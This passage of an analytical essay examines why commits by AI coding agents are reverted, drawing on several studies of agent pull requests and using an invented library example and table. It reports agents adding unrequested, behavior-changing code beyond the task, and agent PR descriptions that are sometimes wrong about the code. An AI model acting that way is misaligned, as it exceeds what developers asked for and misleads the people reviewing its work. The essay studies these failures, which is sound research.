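| Those plus dependency management | 173 | 35% |
| Those plus code quality | 261 | 53% |
| Those plus the four smaller categories | 387 | 78% |

The category totals are consistent with unrequested behavior having caused any share from zero to 78%, though both extremes are unrealistic. If it caused half of the side effects and overengineering, a quarter of the dependency problems and a tenth of the code quality problems, the share would be about 16%. Those fractions are guesses, and other reasonable guesses give anything from a tenth to a third.

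The 25 themes could narrow the range if they separate side effects from overengineering, but they couldn't determine the exact share, because a theme such as "broke another feature" wouldn't show what the developer had asked for. These PRs appear to come from the AIDev dataset, which has 4,923 links between PRs and issues for 33,596 PRs, according to Li and colleagues. At most 15% of the PRs therefore have a linked issue that might contain the request. If the same is true of the PRs with reverts, someone could check about 130 of them against a written request. If the true share were 20%, that sample would be enough to estimate it to within about 7 percentage points.

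### Scope or function

Oukay and colleagues conclude that agents struggle mainly with managing scope and understanding context, rather than with purely functional defects. Their counts support this if side effects, overengineering and dependency problems, which together make up 173 commits, all count as failures of scope or context. Functional incorrectness accounts for 110.

However, a side effect that breaks another page is also a functional defect. If 32 of the 111 commits in the top category belong with the functional ones, the two groups are level at about 141 and 142. Moving a little under 30% of one category therefore reverses the conclusion, and the 126 commits in the four smaller categories could change the result in either direction. The safer reading is that no single kind of problem dominates, and that plain functional errors explain fewer of these reverts than readers who expect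 buggy code from agents might think.

Omissions are hard to place in these categories. If the library's download lacks the due dates, an annotator might file it under functional incorrectness or one of the smaller categories. More often there would be no revert to classify, because developers would just add the missing column. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which examined why developers turned down agents' bug fixes, found some that did not adequately address the requirements. Omissions caught in review never reach the main code. Those that reviewers miss presumably lead to follow-up fixes rather than reverts, so a small share of omissions among reverts would be weak evidence of how often agents leave things out.

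### Reverts inside the pull request

Most of these reverts probably happened before a merge. Oukay and colleagues describe the reverted changes as unsuitable "after integration", which suggests that projects had already accepted them, but they also say that the PRs contain the reverting commits. The commit counts fit the second description better. Oukay and colleagues analyzed 86,315 commits from 33,580 PRs, which is 97% of the 88,576 entries for 33,596 PRs in AIDev's list of the commits in each PR. A commit that undoes a merged PR goes into the main code or a second PR, so it doesn't appear in the list for the original PR.

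The matching numbers aren't proof, and a reverting commit inside an agent's PR can still undo merged code. For example, if a developer asked Copilot to undo last week's merge, Copilot would open a PR whose only commit is a revert. That commit would count as a revert in an agent's PR even if a person wrote the code it undoes. Most of the other reverts are presumably agents undoing their own earlier commits.

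Projects closed without merging or left open at least 8,800 of Oukay and colleagues' 33,580 PRs, since the popular subset contains at most about 24,700 merged PRs. This upper limit uses the merge rates that Nachuma and Zibran found for Codex, Devin and Copilot, and assumes that projects merged every PR by Cursor and Claude Code. The unmerged share is highest for Copilot, since projects merged only 43% of its PRs.

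The elevenfold gap between Codex and Copilot may partly reflect how many commits their PRs contain, although Oukay and colleagues take it as a sign that the agents differ in reliability. An agent can revert its own commit inside a PR only if the PR has more than one commit, and the median merged Codex PR has one, compared with four for Copilot. If Codex tries a change, discards it and then commits only the final version, the history contains no revert. Copilot might make the same mistake and correct it just as quickly, but leave both commits in the history. Some of the gap may reflect better code from Codex, but the reverts can't be used to measure how much.

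The 500 commits are therefore good evidence of why agents' work is undone while still in progress, but weak evidence of why merged changes are undone. Multiplying the 22% by the revert rates that Kraishan or Gupta measured would not give the rate at which projects revert merged code for side effects or overengineering, because the 22% and the revert rates come from different events.

### Surplus code removed before the merge

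Other studies have looked for unwanted code directly, without relying on reverts. *What to Cut?* (Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) counted the methods (named functions) that agents added and that disappeared before the merge. It covered 1,664 merged Python PRs in 197 projects from AIDev, and compared the code before the agent started, when the agent opened the PR, and when the project merged it. A method that was new in the second version and missing from the third counted as deleted, unless the tool ActRef showed that it had only been renamed or moved.

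Of the 12,343 methods the agents had added, 323 (2.6%) were gone by the merge. About three quarters of the PRs were not revised after opening, so no methods could have been removed from them. In the 397 that were revised, 9.9% of the added methods disappeared, 6.0% individually and 3.9% because someone deleted the whole file. ActRef misses about 9% of renames and similar changes, so a few of the 323 probably survived under another name.

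The deleted methods tended to have longer names and more code than those that survived. Some of them may have done what was requested and been deleted because the requirements changed or a reviewer knew of an existing function that did the same job. The study has no human baseline, so it can't show whether 9.9% is high.

The study counted only methods deleted between the opening of the PR and the merge. It therefore shows that reviewers and agents remove some surplus code before merging, but not whether projects find more afterwards. The PRs with no revisions may have had no surplus code, or nobody may have looked for it.

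Surplus code is easy to miss, as an example in *What to Cut?* shows. An agent wrote an eight-line method that prepared data about running containers, and a developer deleted it before the merge. The researchers had asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to predict which methods would survive, and it predicted that this one would. Its answer included praise for the method's clear names and careful handling of the data. Nothing in the method itself showed that the project didn't need it. Overall, GPT-4o identified only 2.6% of the deleted methods. A model trained on features such as length and name identified 82.5%, but only about one in 20 of the methods it flagged was deleted.

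Some unwanted code disappears even earlier, during the developer's conversation with the agent. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, records when users undo or refuse the agent's work. In its September 2026 release, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final commits, up from 44.3% in the April release. The April release covered fewer projects and a different mix of agents, so the rise may not mean that agents improved. The remaining 40.6% includes both drafts that the agent itself replaced and code that the developer rejected, neither of which can appear in a study that starts from commits.

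### Extra behavior in patches that pass their tests

A revert shows that someone objected to a change, but not how many similar changes went through without objection. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, measured this more directly in the laboratory, using 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with 18 models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real issues from Python projects, and DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks in five languages.

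For each run, the researchers divided the agent's final patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. They removed one block at a time, reran the task's tests, and classed the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. They then had a language model write small programs that called the affected code with and without the block, to see whether the block changed the software's behaviour.

In the library example, the task was to add a null check, and its tests presumably cover only books with no catalogue record. Removing the null check makes the tests fail, so that block is needed, but removing the shorter timeout does not, so that block is unneeded. Running the code with a slow catalogue reply would then show that the shorter timeout changes behavior.

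On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded. Of the unneeded blocks checked, 89% changed behavior, for example by raising or hiding an error on certain inputs, and the rest were harmless duplicates or guards that never triggered. So roughly one block in ten changed behavior in a way the tests didn't require. On DeepSWE, about 20% of the blocks were unneeded.

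The share of unrequested blocks may be lower than one in ten, because tests cover only part of what a developer wants. Goel and colleagues treat the unneeded share as an upper limit on true excess. Developers' own patches for the same tasks contained slightly more unneeded code by this measure, about 14% on average on SWE-bench Verified. Some of that code is probably useful for cases that the tests leave out, and the same must be true of some of the agents' extra code.

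Whether agents or developers add more unneeded code depends on how strictly the researchers judge need. Under a second rule, a block also counts as needed if it changes behavior in the same way as the developer's patch. Agents then do 4.5 points worse than developers, whereas under the first rule they do 2.3 points better. But the second rule favors developers because their own patch is the standard. Nearly any block of theirs that changes behavior passes, and only 3% of their code counts as unneeded. The first rule leaves out anything developers wanted beyond what the tests check. The evidence doesn't show that agents are better or worse than people at staying within a task.

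Patch size is also a weak indicator of extra behavior. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer did, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation. Many reviewers would welcome the tests, which caught 68% of the bugs that the researchers planted in the patched code, including some that the task's own tests missed.

The unneeded code was also seldom left behind by accident. Agents wrote only 4% of it while exploring or debugging, and 83% while writing the fix. *TRIM* (2026) starts from the premise that unnecessary changes build up as an agent edits and tests its way to a working patch. Goel and colleagues found little such build-up. Of the code written while revising a fix, 29% was unneeded, compared with 25% of the code from the first attempt. The two accounts may describe different agents and tasks, but if unneeded code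 is mostly part of the fix from the start, it will look deliberate to a reviewer.

When Goel and colleagues asked the agents to audit their own patches, the agents identified 36% of the unneeded code, and about a third of the code they proposed to remove was needed. Removing every block that the visible tests didn't require caught 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the code it removed was needed. A reviewer who has only the patch and the tests also has trouble telling which code is unneeded.

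### Which way reverts mislead

Reverts are a filtered sample of faults. A fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it and then chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it. If $f_i$ is the number of faults of type $i$, $n_i$ the share that someone notices and $r_i$ the share of noticed faults that end in a revert, the type's share of all reverts is

$$s_i = \frac{f_i\, n_i\, r_i}{\sum_j f_j\, n_j\, r_j}$$

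Suppose 220 of the library's merged PRs each have one fault. The numbers in the table are invented, but they reflect likely differences between the types.

| | Unrequested behavior | Defect | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRs with the fault | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Someone notices | 25 | 64 | 30 |
| Developers revert the PR | 5 | 16 | 3 |

Unrequested behavior accounts for 45% of the faults but only 21% of the reverts, because nobody notices most of it. For example, an agent asked to add a null check might also shorten the time a page waits for the catalogue. The person who asked for the null check has no reason to test that wait, and if the catalogue usually responds in one second, the shorter timeout may cause no trouble for months.

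Review catches some unrequested behavior that users would miss, but Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' PRs have no recorded human review. They also cite a finding that agents' PR descriptions are occasionally wrong about the code. A developer who reads only the description before merging won't learn about unrequested behavior that it leaves out.

Developers who notice unrequested behavior may not revert the PR. If the behavior is a small part of a useful PR, they can delete those few lines and keep the rest. Like a silent rewrite, that deletion may not turn up in a search for reverts.

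However, once people notice unrequested behavior, they may be more willing to revert it than to revert a defect, especially if the PR contains little else. Deleting an unwanted feature solves the problem completely, while a developer who reverts a defective feature still has to build it again. If the library's developers reverted 20 of the 25 extras they noticed instead of five, unrequested behavior would make up 51% of the library's reverts, slightly more than its true share of the faults.

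Overall, counting reverts probably still underestimates how often unrequested behavior was the cause, since nobody reverts a change they haven't noticed, however easy it is to remove. The direction of the bias is less clear for reverts inside a PR, which are probably most of Oukay and colleagues' sample. Failing tests will prompt an agent to undo functional errors, which raises the count of defects. But a reviewer who writes "please leave the timeout alone" will also prompt a reverting commit, for an unrequested change so small that nobody would have reverted the whole PR over it after the merge.

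Unrequested behavior that leads to a revert after a merge is likely to be the most damaging kind, because people notice it. Nobody could have overlooked the outage that Amazon's agent Kiro caused, and a download button that also renews people's loans would bring complaints within days. Extra file formats that nobody uses could stay in the code for years, so a study of reverts would miss them.
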